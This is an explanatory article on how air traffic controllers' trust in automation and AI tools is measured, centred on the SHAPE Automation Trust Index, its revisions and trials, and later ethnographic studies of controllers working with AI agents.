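# Measuring Air Traffic Controllers' Trust and Mental Workload When They Work With Automation and AI

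## What is measured when a controller's trust is measured, and why?

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft safely separated, and since the 1990s many of them have had software that predicts problems. The organisations that develop such software want to know before it enters service whether controllers will use it well. In trials they therefore ask controllers how far they trust the tool, measure how hard the controllers are working, and report both results as performance figures. One of the trust questionnaires, the SHAPE Automation Trust Index (SATI), came from a project that EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, began in 2000. SHAPE stands for Solutions for Human-Automation Partnerships in European ATM (air traffic management). This practice assumes that a trust score indicates whether a controller will rely on a tool when it is right and overrule it when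 it is wrong, which is hard to check.

### A controller's work

Most controllers are area controllers, who sit in a control centre rather than an airport tower and handle flights between airports, according to a controller writing for NATS (2015), the main British provider of air traffic control. Each centre divides its airspace into adjoining three-dimensional blocks called sectors. In the airspace that the NATS controller describes, any two aircraft must stay at least 1,000 feet apart vertically or five nautical miles apart horizontally. A conflict is a predicted loss of that minimum distance. In the United States, one or two controllers staff a sector, and a controller typically handles between 5 and 15 aircraft at once, according to NASA's *How Air Traffic Control Works*.

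Controllers work in a loop of scanning, planning and executing. According to *The Area Controller*, an entry in SKYbrary, an online reference work on aviation safety, they usually look at each aircraft for a second or two and try not to leave any unattended for more than a minute. They keep this up for an hour or two until their next break. When two flight paths look likely to cross, the controller estimates how close the aircraft will come. If the gap is too small, the controller tells one of them to change level, turn, take a more direct route or change speed.

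Usually two people share a sector. The executive controller talks to the pilots, and the planner controller arranges with neighbouring sectors how each flight will enter and leave. In an example from SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller*, a pilot at about 32,000 feet wants to climb to 40,000. The planner sees that another aircraft will leave the sector at the same point at 40,000 feet, and sets the exit level at 38,000. A third aircraft will cross at 36,000, so the planner advises stopping the climb at 34,000 for now. A few minutes later the executive notices that the flight is climbing fast enough to clear the crossing aircraft, and the two agree to let it continue. Each controller also watches for the other's mistakes. Nearly all the work in this example is prediction and checking, which the tools partly take over.

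### Alerts, predictions and resolutions

Short-term conflict alert (STCA) requires the least trust from a controller. The software compares aircraft tracks and shows a warning on the radar display when two aircraft are too close or soon will be, usually within two minutes. Two airliners flying head-on at 500 knots each close about 33 nautical miles in two minutes, so the controller has to look at once. SKYbrary's *Short Term Conflict Alert (STCA)* classes the alert as a safety net, and EUROCONTROL recommends excluding it when calculating how much traffic a sector can handle. In principle, then, controllers' ordinary work doesn't depend on it. Responding to a false alert takes a few seconds of the controller's attention.

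Medium-term conflict detection (MTCD) looks up to 20 minutes ahead, and the iFACTS tool at NATS looks 18 minutes ahead. The software has to forecast each aircraft's path, and because an airliner covers more than 150 nautical miles in 20 minutes, a change of wind or a slow climb can make the forecast wrong. According to SKYbrary's *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)*, a planner who sees a possible conflict either lets it go because it will probably dissolve, removes it by changing the level at which a flight enters or leaves the sector, or passes it to the executive. The purpose is to solve more problems early and leave fewer for the executive. But a planner who works this way will be tempted to stop searching for conflicts that the tool has not listed. Trusting an empty list is riskier than trusting a warning, because the planner can check a warning but gives up part of the scan when no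 conflict is listed.

Resolution tools propose a solution to a conflict or carry one out. How much trust they require depends on who makes the final decision. The literature review in SHAPE's three-part *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation by the engineering psychologists Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 it acts first and informs the human afterwards. A controller at level 4 can compare the suggestion with their own plan, but a busy controller at level 6 may run out of time to do so.

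Developers now build some tools with machine learning, so the software derives its output from recorded or simulated traffic, and no engineer writes the rule behind a given piece of advice. That makes the old remedy of explaining to controllers how the tool works harder to apply. Trust in these tools has also become a concern outside the control room. In October 2026, *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (Rose, 2026) described the US Federal Aviation Administration's overhaul of its systems as coming amid rising public anxiety about AI. The next day, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported that a sceptical congressman felt somewhat reassured about an AI-powered tool at Washington-area airports after talking with the agency's head. The questionnaires, however, measure trust among the controllers who use the tools.

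### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most research on automation starts from the definition of trust in Lee and See (2004). *Trust in Automation*, their review of work from several disciplines, describes trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain of the outcome and vulnerable to a bad one. The agent can be a person or a machine. The definition does not apply when the outcome is certain or nothing is at stake.

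Trustworthiness is how well the tool actually performs its task, whatever anyone thinks of it. Reliance is what the person does, such as following the tool's advice or leaving a task to it. Lee and See separate trust from reliance using a chain from social psychology. Beliefs about the tool shape an attitude, which is trust; the attitude shapes an intention; and the intention leads to behaviour, which is reliance, if circumstances allow. Often they don't, as when an operator trusts the automation and means to use it but has no time to switch it on. An overloaded controller may also, at least in principle, accept a suggestion they doubt because checking it would take too long. Lee and See warn that defining trust as an intention or a behaviour risks confusing its effects with those of workload, self-confidence and situation awareness.

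SHAPE moved partly in that direction. Its literature review started from Madsen and Gregor's definition, in which a user who trusts a decision aid is both "confident in, and willing to act on" what it offers. Kelly and colleagues replaced the original's artificially intelligent aid with a "computer-based tool" and dropped confidence from their final wording. In the *Guidelines* volume on measurement, Goillau, Kelly and colleagues (2003) then added information to the things a user might act on, so that the definition would cover STCA and MTCD as well as tools that give advice. The resulting definition of trust is "the extent to which a user is willing to act" on a tool's information, recommendations, actions and decisions.

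The SHAPE definition leans towards behaviour because it treats trust as willingness to act, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Yet the same volumes describe trust as an internal state that researchers can only infer. This difference affects any later test of the scores. If a questionnaire asks controllers whether they would act on a tool's advice, the wording itself produces some agreement between their answers and their actions. A low answer may also reflect a crowded sector as much as a poor opinion of the tool.

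Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The psychologists Parasuraman and Riley gave the two ways of falling short their usual names, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying too much, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't notice that the navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Disuse is relying too little. Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit of automation. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the tool's trustworthiness. Trust that exceeds what the tool can do is called overtrust and tends to produce misuse, while trust that falls short of it is called distrust and tends to produce disuse.

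### One detector, three controllers

Suppose three controllers use a conflict detector that labels 100 pairs of aircraft "conflict" or "no conflict" and gets 95 right. The trusting controller follows every verdict. The wary controller has seen the tool fail and overrules it 20 times, catching four of the five errors but rejecting 16 correct verdicts. The selective controller overrules it six times, catching the same four errors but rejecting only two correct verdicts.

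| Controller | Right verdicts followed (of 95) | Wrong verdicts overruled (of 5) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusting | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Wary | 79 | 4 | 83 |
| Selective | 93 | 4 | 97 |

By this count, overtrust causes fewer errors than distrust, as one should expect with a tool this good, but the count treats all errors alike. If four of the five wrong verdicts are false warnings and one is a missed conflict, the trusting controller gives pilots four needless instructions and leaves two aircraft on conflicting courses. Controllers also seem to weigh the errors unequally. Kelly and colleagues describe a small simulation by Masalonis and co-workers in which trust ratings were lower when an aid had missed a conflict than when it had given a false alarm. Kelly (2003), in the *Guidelines* volume of principles, reports that experience with STCA suggests controllers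 will accept a false-alarm rate of a few per cent, provided the system never misses a real close conflict.

A fourth controller might correctly believe that the tool is right 95 times in 100 and follow it exactly 95 times, but overrule five good verdicts and accept all five bad ones. This controller would make only 90 correct decisions even though their trust exactly matched the tool's average performance, so calibration in this overall sense is not enough for appropriate reliance. Unlike this controller, the selective controller has some idea of where the tool fails, perhaps with climbing aircraft. Lee and See call this specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions of a tool, and a single overall rating cannot measure it.

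A missed error does not prove that someone was careless. Kelly and colleagues report the psychologist Neville Moray's argument that checking a highly reliable system less often is rational, and that even the best possible schedule of checks will miss some faults. To call a trusting controller complacent, an observer would need to know how often the controller checked the system, as well as what the controller missed.

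### Why trust and workload go together

The table also leaves out the mental workload that the wary controller's checking adds. Mental workload, which many project documents call cognitive load, is how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task takes up. It is central to the case for automation in air traffic control because if a tool lowers the workload per aircraft, the same controller can handle more aircraft. For that reason, the 1990s simulation trials that Kelly and colleagues reviewed routinely asked controllers to rate their workload, but none of them measured trust.

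Controllers still brought up trust in their remarks. PHARE, a EUROCONTROL research programme, tested a planning tool that sometimes led planners to send one aircraft climbing in front of another. The executive controllers did not trust such plans and watched these flights closely, which may have added to their workload. The trial did not show the expected gain in capacity, and its organisers cited mistrust of the tools as one reason. In a later PHARE trial, ambiguous and contradictory conflict information sent controllers back to their old working methods, which now hindered them. Neither trial was designed to test the effect of mistrust, so they cannot show how much of the missing capacity was due to it, but they do explain why SHAPE wanted a trust measure alongside the workload measure.

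Projects often turn such measures into key performance indicators (KPIs), defined numbers by which a project or system is judged. Normally either a higher or a lower KPI is better, but neither direction is always better for trust. Kelly stresses that training should aim for an appropriate level of trust, and should make controllers distrust an unreliable system. A project that counts every rise in the trust score as a success would have to rate the controller who trusts readily above the one who trusts selectively.

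### Why measure before a tool goes live

Most measurement takes place in real-time simulations, where controllers handle simulated traffic at normal speed on realistic displays. Errors there can't hurt anyone, so the organisers can stage failures and rare emergencies. Simulation also lets a project discover a loss of trust while engineers can still alter the tool, which matters because, according to Kelly, trust is easy to lose and distrust is hard to change. However, the prototype must already be fairly reliable, because a simulator that keeps breaking down lowers trust even when the participants know why.

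Controllers also know that the traffic in a simulator is not real. Lee and See define trust as involving vulnerability, and controllers face little of it there. Kelly therefore recommends shadow mode as a further step, in which the new tool runs on live traffic while the existing system stays in charge. Controllers can then see how the tool performs with real flights, although no flights depend on it yet. European developers have used both methods. SESAR JU's *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support tools ease complex traffic management tasks* lists several real-time simulations and a shadow-mode trial for one set of tools. EUROCONTROL ran real-time simulations of MTCD at its experimental centre in Brétigny, France, in 1999 and 2000, followed by operational trials at European control centres. Those trials led to the conclusion that the tool needed more refinement and validation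 before it went into operation.

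## What does the SHAPE Automation Trust Index ask?

EUROCONTROL asked DERA, the British defence research agency that later became QinetiQ, to devise SATI. It wanted a questionnaire that controllers could complete during a real-time simulation without much disruption, and that would help designers see why trust was high or low. Goillau and colleagues, who wrote it, expected it to keep changing, and it has changed so much that a SATI score means little unless the reader knows which version produced it.

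### From 25 statements to seven ratings

The index draws mainly on the Human-Computer Trust scale, which Madsen and Gregor presented in 2000. Its 25 items are split evenly among five constructs. Three cover whether the user sees the computer as reliable, technically competent and understandable. The other two, faith and personal attachment, concern feelings. Users rate how far they agree with each statement. Goillau and colleagues preferred this scale to the alternatives partly because they found its wording less emotional and partly because Madsen and Gregor reported evidence of its validity.

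SATI, however, has seven questions of its own instead of Madsen and Gregor's 25 items. Madsen and Gregor had chosen the five constructs with the most predictive validity from a list of ten. From the same list, Goillau and colleagues chose the seven they considered least ambiguous for air traffic management: reliability, accuracy, understanding, faith, liking, familiarity and robustness. At least two of the seven must therefore be constructs that Madsen and Gregor had dropped. SATI also has only one question per dimension, where the original scale had five, so a controller who misreads a question has no other chance to give the intended answer for that dimension. Because of these differences, the evidence for Madsen and Gregor's scale does not carry over to SATI, which needed evidence of its own.

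The dimensions are also not sharply defined. The volume refers readers to a glossary of 17 terms, but the glossary has no entry for understanding, liking, familiarity or robustness. Readers have to infer what those four mean from the wording of the questions.

### A day with version 0.2a

Version 0.2a is the latest version that Goillau and colleagues describe as tested. Before the day's first run, controllers write down their name, nationality, sex, sector and role. They then mark their overall trust in "the total system" on a line from 0% (no trust) to 100% (complete trust). They also write what changes would raise their trust, and whether they would handle live traffic with the tools. The instructions let them draw on their experience of simulations in general or of this system in particular, so on the first morning one controller may be rating simulators while another rates a tool they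 have just learned to use.

After the last run, controllers rate a named tool on the seven dimensions, each on a scale from −5 to +5.

| Dimension | What the controller judges |
| --- | --- |
| Reliability | How much of the time the tool is operational |
| Accuracy | Whether the data it displays are correct |
| Understanding | Whether its behaviour and displayed intentions make sense |
| Faith | How far to believe the system in unknown situations |
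| Liking | How much the controller likes using it |
| Familiarity | How easy, natural and friendly it is to use |
| Robustness | How well it recovers from errors |

Some of these questions fit a conflict detector badly. A detector that runs all day without a software crash deserves the top score for reliability, even if it misses conflicts. The accuracy question should capture those misses, but it is about displayed data, and a missed conflict is never displayed. The familiarity question is about ease of use, but its scale runs from "not familiar" to "familiar", so a controller who has used a clumsy tool for a month could reasonably mark either side.

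Controllers next rank the seven dimensions from 1 (least important) to 7 (most important), using each number once. Then they give five more percentages, for their trust in the tool, in their team colleagues, in the simulated system, in others such as pilots, and in themselves. This part of the form is based on distributed cognition, the theory that people do some of their thinking with things outside their heads, such as radar displays and paper flight strips. Goillau and colleagues thought trust might be distributed in the same way, but they had not tested the idea. The form ends with a second mark on the overall trust line, a space to explain any change since the morning, and room for comments.

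A project can use these parts separately. The overall line alone gives a quick reading before and after a run, and the full set gives designers more detail. But the volume doesn't say how to combine the answers into one score. The ranks add up to 28, so if a project used them as weights, the top dimension would count for 25 per cent of the score and the bottom one for under 4 per cent, even if the controller thought they were close in importance.

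In a supplement, controllers state what they understand by trust, which failure rates they would accept and how much confidence they have in pilots and other controllers. They also list the automated systems at their home centre and mark, in separate columns, whether they use each one and whether they trust it. Unlike anything on the main form, these columns can reveal systems that controllers use but don't trust, or trust but don't use. The answers are still the controllers' own account of what they do.

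### Two trials at Brétigny

The SHAPE team tried out the questionnaire twice in late 2000, both times at EUROCONTROL's experimental centre at Brétigny. They added it to simulations that other projects had already planned. The team wanted to find out whether the questionnaire worked, and left the evaluation of the tools to those projects.

The first was CORA1, a simulation of the airspace around Reims named after the Conflict Resolution Assistant. Its tools included the conflict detector MTCD, the short-term alert STCA, aids for monitoring flights and a window for vertical planning. On 23, 24 and 27 November, two Irish and two Romanian controllers filled in version 0.1 each morning and again after the third exercise. They completed every section but had trouble ranking the dimensions. They also saw no difference between accuracy and reliability, which suggests that two of the seven ratings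 recorded the same opinion.

The second trial was part of FRAP5, the fifth Free Route Airspace Project, and ran from 11 to 13 December with twenty Scandinavian and German controllers. They worked without MTCD on the first day and with it on the second. Each day they filled in version 0.2 in the morning and again after the second exercise. On the third day they answered the supplement. The simulation had had frequent technical faults the week before. The controllers arrived with very little trust in it or in the tools, and their average scores were low.

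Goillau and colleagues took the low averages as a sign that SATI is sensitive to how reliable a system is. This is plausible, but the trial is weak evidence for it. They report no figures for the averages and made no comparison with a simulator that worked. The day with MTCD also came after the day without it, so practice or the simulator's recovery could explain a difference between the two days as easily as the tool could.

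The controllers also said that a person asked about a whole system will rate it at the level of its least trusted part. If so, a simulator that keeps failing will lower the score of a good conflict detector running on it, and a project could redesign the wrong part. The remedy was to ask a separate set of questions about each tool.

FRAP5 also showed that version 0.2 of the form lacked a question about usefulness. Some controllers did not use MTCD because they did not trust its reliability, while others saw no practical use for it. Controllers also objected to the word "trust", which they treated as a matter of yes or no, and said that their confidence varied instead.

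In other comments, controllers said they found the form simple, liked its smiley face and could manage the before-and-after ratings, but saw no need to rank the dimensions after every run.

### Sixteen criteria and an untested revision

Goillau and colleagues then went through the questionnaire with two experienced former controllers from the United Kingdom. The former controllers thought it looked reasonable but was too complex, and that its wording would be hard for controllers to follow. They also doubted that many controllers would answer truthfully about their trust in colleagues, which is understandable because the form carries the controller's name.

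The SHAPE team had agreed 16 criteria for success with EUROCONTROL, each with a rating from 1 (not met) to 5 (fully met). Some pull against each other, since a form can hardly be both concise and detailed. The two former controllers rated eight of the criteria:

- practical
- simple
- concise
- quick and easy to use
- acceptable to controllers
- valid as a measure of trust
- detailed enough
- understandable to all nationalities

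The raters gave version 0.2a "moderately low" ratings and expected a revised version to do better. Ratings for four more criteria came from experience in the two trials: use in real-time simulations, questions about context, value for diagnosis, and agreement with the controllers' own view of trust.

The remaining four had no rating: whether the form distracts controllers from the traffic, whether filling it in alters the trust it is meant to measure, whether it fits theoretical models, and whether it predicts anything. Prediction matters most for a project meant to find out how controllers will behave with a tool. The revision's better marks also deserve some caution, because the two people who gave them had suggested many of the changes, and nobody had yet filled in the new form.

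On version 0.3 of the form, controllers first rate the simulation on a line marked bad, OK and good. They then answer yes or no to whether they are prepared to trust the simulated system, and mark their confidence on a line from 0 to 100%. They answer all three questions in the morning and again after the day's runs. They also fill in a separate sheet for each tool, with six ratings from −5 to +5. Usefulness is a new rating, reliability now also covers robustness, which the reviewers found almost identical, and a plain question about ease of use replaces familiarity. The form still includes percentage ratings of confidence in colleagues and pilots, despite the reviewers' doubts.

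The question about faith was dropped after reviewers argued that controllers could not answer it, since they would not know how a tool performs in unknown situations. This is a fair point about evidence, but controllers do form expectations about situations they have not met, and Lee and See's definition of trust includes that kind of uncertainty. Dropping the question removed the only rating that covered situations beyond the traffic in the simulator.

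Neither trial compared SATI scores with what controllers did. CORA1 had too few controllers, and faults prevented the comparison at FRAP5. Goillau and colleagues say they had not established SATI's empirical validity, which would require its scores to agree statistically with objective measures of the work. They recommended a large and reliable simulation to compare the scores with the amount of traffic handled, the number of interactions with a tool, or how often a controller asked a colleague for help. Such a comparison would have been a start, but it could not show whether controllers relied on a tool at the right moments. A controller who often opens a tool's window may be following its advice or checking it out of suspicion.

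### The six-item form

According to *SHAPE*, SKYbrary's page on the project, SHAPE revised its questionnaires in 2007 to make them easier to use, to improve how consistently and accurately they measure, and to give better guidance on analysing the data. The page gives no figures for the improvement. The revised set has four questionnaires, covering trust (SATI), mental workload, situation awareness and teamwork. Projects can use them in operational trials as well as in simulations.

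Two later studies suggest which form projects now use. In *Trust Observations in Validation Exercises* (2011), Amato, Felici and colleagues described a SATI with six aspects: utility, reliability, accuracy, understanding, robustness and confidence. That list matches neither of the 2003 forms, so it presumably comes from the 2007 revision. In *From Tower to Center* (2026), Metz, Hagl and Jakobi used SATI with a seven-point response scale from 0 ("never") to 6 ("always"), citing a 2008 paper by Dehn.

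| What controllers rate | Version 0.2a | Version 0.3 | Six-item form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usefulness | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understanding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness | Yes | Merged with reliability | Yes |
| Faith | Yes | No | No |
| Liking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Familiarity or ease of use | Familiarity | Ease of use | No |
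| Confidence | Only as self-confidence | On separate lines | Yes |

The six-item form is shorter and keeps closer to the tool's performance, but it still mixes beliefs about the tool's reliability, accuracy and robustness with the controller's own state of confidence. In Lee and See's account, beliefs come before the attitude of trust and help to produce it. Usefulness may not belong in a trust score. The FRAP5 controllers who ignored MTCD because it did not help them would have lowered its score even if they doubted none of its warnings.

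The wording can also vary between projects. Amato and colleagues adapted the six points to their own exercises. Such changes probably make the questions clearer to the controllers taking part, but they make the scores harder to compare with those from other projects.

### Scoring an answer sheet

Suppose a controller, Anna, fills in the six-item form after a day with a conflict detector. Assume that "always" is the favourable answer to each item, as the names of the aspects suggest. Anna found the tool's behaviour easy to follow and noticed it make several mistakes. She gives it 4 for usefulness, 2 for reliability, 1 for accuracy, 5 for understanding, 1 for robustness and 2 for confidence.

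The six answers add up to 15, and dividing by six gives 2.5, slightly below the midpoint of 3. Amato and colleagues and Metz and colleagues report results on the same 0 to 6 scale as the answers, which is consistent with a plain average. To describe a whole group, a project team then takes the mean or the median of the individual scores.

The score of 2.5 does not estimate how often the tool is right. If the detector gives 95 correct verdicts in 100, no number between 0 and 6 is the correct level of trust in it. The older forms use percentages, but their scales run from "no trust" to "complete trust", so a mark at 95% does not mean that the controller expects five errors in a hundred. To judge calibration, a project would need to ask separately how often the controller expects the tool to be wrong.

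Now suppose that a second controller, Ben, missed most of the training and worked the same traffic.

| Item (0 = never, 6 = always) | Anna | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usefulness | 4 | 2 |
| Reliability | 2 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 4 |
| Understanding | 5 | 1 |
| Robustness | 1 | 3 |
| Confidence | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 15 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Ben has noticed few mistakes but can't tell why the tool lists one pair of aircraft and leaves out another. His average is the same as Anna's, but her answers are a reason to fix the detector and his are a reason to train him. Readers can't see this difference if a report gives only the average. Even the separate answers don't establish the cause, because Ben's low mark for understanding could also come from a confusing display, which more training would not fix.

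### A poor tool or too little training

Neville Moray, who reviewed SHAPE's work on trust, saw the same ambiguity in real scores. Goillau and colleagues report his view that a low score may mean either that the system is untrustworthy and needs changing, or that controllers need more training before they can develop suitable trust. Training is more likely to be the remedy when the score doesn't match what engineers know about the system's reliability. If the system really is unreliable, Kelly and colleagues note, controllers are right to have little trust in it.

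The training explanation is hard to rule out in simulations because they usually last a few weeks, whereas controllers use an operational tool for years. The SATI trials took only days. The two former controllers also expected trust in a simulator to differ from trust at work. Moray disagreed because, in his work with British military fighter controllers, he had found no difference between how they worked in the simulator and with real aircraft. But people can work the same way in both settings and still trust a tool more when its errors are harmless.

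Repeating the questionnaire as controllers gain practice can help separate the two explanations. Amato and colleagues did this with a new tool that gave controllers advice. Controllers had mistrusted the tool in an earlier session because it offered them limited support, so the researchers added SATI to the next one. They compared current practice with two set-ups of the tool, a flexible one and a stricter one that left controllers less room to depart from its advice. Current practice scored highest and the strict set-up lowest. Over successive scenarios, the flexible set-up's score rose and the strict set-up's score fell.

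If unfamiliarity had been the only problem, both scores should have risen. The fall suggests that controllers found real faults in the strict set-up, and in interviews they described it as unworkable. Work records also show that controllers in different sectors spent substantially more time talking to one another under the strict set-up, apparently because those in the sector responsible for sequencing flights were working around the tool's limits. The rise for the flexible set-up is harder to interpret. The researchers got the impression from interviews that controllers had adapted their own procedures to it, so part of the growing trust may have been confidence in their workarounds.

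More than practice and the quality of the tool can influence a score. Metz and colleagues trained eight controllers from Braunschweig airport and five flight information officers from Emden to work in a remote tower, where staff watch an airport through cameras. Both groups used the same kind of working position and filled in SATI after each of five simulation runs, the last of which was an exam. The controllers' average rose from 3.04 to 3.46 and the officers' from 4.83 to 5.30, but neither rise was statistically significant.

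The gap between the groups was about 1.8 points, roughly four times as large as either group's gain. It is hard to say why, because all the officers had come straight from their training academy, while the controllers had held their licences for about ten years on average, and the two airports had different traffic. An average for everyone also depends on how many people come from each group. The average for all 13 people after the exam is 4.17, but with five controllers and eight officers, and the same group averages, it would have been 4.59. That difference is as large as the controllers' whole gain over five runs.

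## What do controllers mean when they say they trust a tool?

Most of the controllers at FRAP5, the second of the Brétigny trials, thought that they either trusted a tool or didn't, and that only confidence came in degrees. A "57% trust level" therefore meant nothing to them, and they rejected the assumption behind a SATI average, that trust is a matter of degree. Goillau and colleagues called this a key finding because it contradicted most of the research behind SATI. That research was done mainly with simulated industrial plants, where Muir and Moray had concluded that trust could take any level between none and total.

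### What the FRAP5 controllers agreed to

On the third day of the trial, the team asked controllers whether they agreed with statements based on their own distinction between trust and confidence. Of the controllers, 78% agreed that they either trust air traffic control automation or do not, and 78% agreed that they have various degrees of confidence in it. Another statement was that they need a minimum level of trust before they will use automation. The 56% who agreed put that level at 99.95% to 100% reliability, and the other 44% could not name a level. Controllers said an acceptable failure rate was "never" or once a year, and in terms of interactions, "never" or once in 100,000.

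Twenty controllers took part, but two probably skipped these items. The agreement percentages fit 18 answers, with 14, 14 and 10 controllers agreeing, whereas twenty answers would give multiples of 5%. If two did skip them, at least six controllers agreed both that trust is all or nothing and that they need a minimum level of it. They may have read "level of trust" as the tool's reliability, which is what their own percentages describe.

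The failure rates are also inconsistent with each other. If a controller consults automated tools 40,000 times a year, a reliability of 99.95% would allow 20 failures a year, while one failure in 100,000 uses would allow one every two and a half years. The controllers probably meant that failures should be very rare, without having worked out a limit.

The 78% agreement that trust is all or nothing is also weaker evidence than it seems. The controllers had already discussed trust with the team in group debriefings, so their answers were not independent of one another. The statement is close to a truism because someone who trusts a tool moderately could still agree that they either trust it or don't. The two former British controllers who later reviewed SATI took the same view, but the team had started that discussion with the FRAP5 supplement, which already contained the distinction.

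The former controllers went further and said that controllers trust the equipment they use and no other. If so, trust is the same as reliance, and a trust score could not predict reliance because it would already be a measure of it. The FRAP5 controllers who ignored MTCD only because they saw no use for it are a counterexample.

### Why controllers resist a percentage

One reason is legal liability. A FRAP5 controller said that after an accident a judge would ask why controllers had relied on a tool they didn't trust, and that if it didn't work they should have said so. On that view, marking 57% on a form with your name on it is an admission, even with a promise of confidentiality. The former British controllers similarly objected to naming an acceptable failure rate because they thought it would amount to endorsing a system that may fail.

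Controllers are "still ultimately responsible for their decisions", according to José Manuel Cordero of CRIDA, which coordinated an AI project called TAPAS (quoted by CORDIS, the European Commission's research results service). Some of their yes-or-no answers may therefore reflect what they feel able to admit more than what they expect of a tool.

Another reason is that the kind of failure mattered more to the controllers than the number of failures. They said they could trust a tool that failed to warn them of complex conflicts, such as two aircraft merging, but that a single missed head-on conflict would end their trust. This makes sense if controllers treat an error as evidence of what else the tool might miss. They can learn to watch merging aircraft themselves, but if the tool misses the simplest kind of conflict, they have no idea what it will miss next. Two tools could both be 99.95%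 reliable and differ in which kind of conflict they miss.

Kelly likewise advises developers that MTCD must not miss conflicts that the controller can clearly see. Controllers tolerate some false alarms, but controllers at FRAP5 found obvious errors especially annoying, such as an alert for two aircraft that will pass sixty miles apart.

Controllers also minded hidden faults more than visible ones. The former British controllers said that they work round equipment that is obviously broken, but when nobody can tell it is faulty, they don't know they need to compensate. Moray compared this to mode errors in aircraft, where the crew misjudge what state the automation is in. FRAP5 controllers said that unless they know when a tool is wrong, they have to monitor it as well as the traffic. One comment praised displays that show a system's confidence in its answers. Such a display would be little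 use to someone who could only accept or reject the tool as a whole.

### Moray's two replies

Moray doubted that the reliability figures came from experience. He suggested asking controllers how many system failures they had seen in the previous month, to find out whether the rates they called acceptable were "wishful thinking". A controller who says one failure a year is acceptable, but saw three last month and still uses the system, tolerates more failures than they said they would.

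He also proposed a way to reconcile the controllers' descriptions with the earlier research. Trust could vary continuously but act like a switch once it passes a threshold, much as a thermostat turns a gradual change in temperature into "on" or "off". On this account, controllers were describing whether their trust had passed the threshold, while researchers were measuring its underlying level. Moray suggested measuring trust with fuzzy sets, a branch of mathematics that allows partial membership in a category, so a tool might count as "trusted" to a degree of 0.7.

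The controllers' description of how they use tools fits this quite well. They said they don't use a tool they don't trust, and use a trusted one only when their confidence in it for the current situation exceeds a threshold set by past experience. They also said they monitored some colleagues, systems and pilots more than others, so the amount of checking varied even if trust was all-or-nothing. Nobody at FRAP5 measured the confidence threshold, and Goillau and colleagues thought SATI would need more basic research before it could include fuzzy measures.

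### Trust in UK control rooms

About 25 years later, researchers from Project Bluebird heard controllers talk about trust quite differently. Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, develops AI agents for air traffic control. *Trustworthy AI* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2025) reports an ethnographic study, in which researchers observe people at their normal work. The researchers visited two UK operations rooms and watched trainees in simulators. They also talked with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college, for about an hour at a time.

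They concluded that trust in a tool has "contours" rather than being binary, meaning that it is higher in some situations than in others. One controller said that when they wanted an aircraft to climb, at least half of the potential conflicts a tool showed "were never conflicts", and that the skill lay in weeding these out. Another called about 90% of a tool's output "spot on" but did not fully trust it in situations where it had caught them out before.

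Procter and Rouncefield (2026) describe in *Trust & Air Traffic Control* how controllers find these weak spots. They remember unusual cases that have misled them or a colleague, and they reason from how the tool works. When in doubt, they compare its output with that of other tools. They are also trained never to rely solely on a tool when making a decision. Controllers on the same watch, a group that works the same shifts, share tips, and different watches use the same tools in different ways. Two watches might therefore give the same tool different trust scores.

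Controllers in these studies believe they know where their tools are weak, but the studies don't show how accurate that belief is. Neither paper reports how often controllers checked a tool or how often their caution was justified. The tools in these studies also do less than the ones Bluebird is developing. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), tools now in operation identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths but don't suggest what to do. A controller can check a warning by looking at two aircraft, but checking a proposed instruction also means considering its effect on the surrounding traffic.

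Bluebird's researchers have begun to study that harder case. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while they watched two agents control a simulated sector. Hawk follows rules, and Falcon calculates plans for all the aircraft together. The display showed Falcon's plans and which other aircraft each agent treated as relevant to a decision.

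In one case Hawk treated an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it at 12 knots. The controllers thought this far too cautious, because the faster aircraft would need five minutes to gain one nautical mile. They also criticised Hawk for continuing to steer an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation.

One controller described a growing "amount of negativity" towards an agent that repeatedly failed to act early on a pair of aircraft. The controller was gradually losing trust in the agent, although nobody watching had to decide whether to use it. Procter and colleagues also found that controllers could understand an agent and consider it safe, yet not trust it because it fell short of their standards of good controlling. A low trust rating could therefore mean that controllers find an agent's work clumsy, even if they think it is safe.

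### Adopting a tool and using it

The two accounts conflict less if the FRAP5 controllers were talking about whether to adopt a tool and the UK controllers about how to use one from moment to moment. Some evidence supports this reading. FRAP5 controllers suggested asking other controllers about trust with questions such as whether they would work live traffic with the tools, or could imagine them in the control room in five years' time. These are yes-or-no questions about adoption. The UK controllers were describing tools already in service, where they only had to decide what to do about a particular warning. An ethnographer in an operations room is also unlikely to see tools that controllers refused to accept.

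A tool that is right 90% of the time fails 200 times as often as one that is 99.95% reliable. The figures may differ this much because the FRAP5 statements were about automation in general, and the preceding question had given the telephone system and radar as examples alongside STCA. Controllers can work with a conflict detector that is wrong one time in ten, but hardly with a radar that is wrong that often. The 90% was also one controller's impression, not a measurement.

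The form of the questions probably mattered too. An agree-or-disagree statement invites a firm position, while an hour's conversation leaves room for exceptions.

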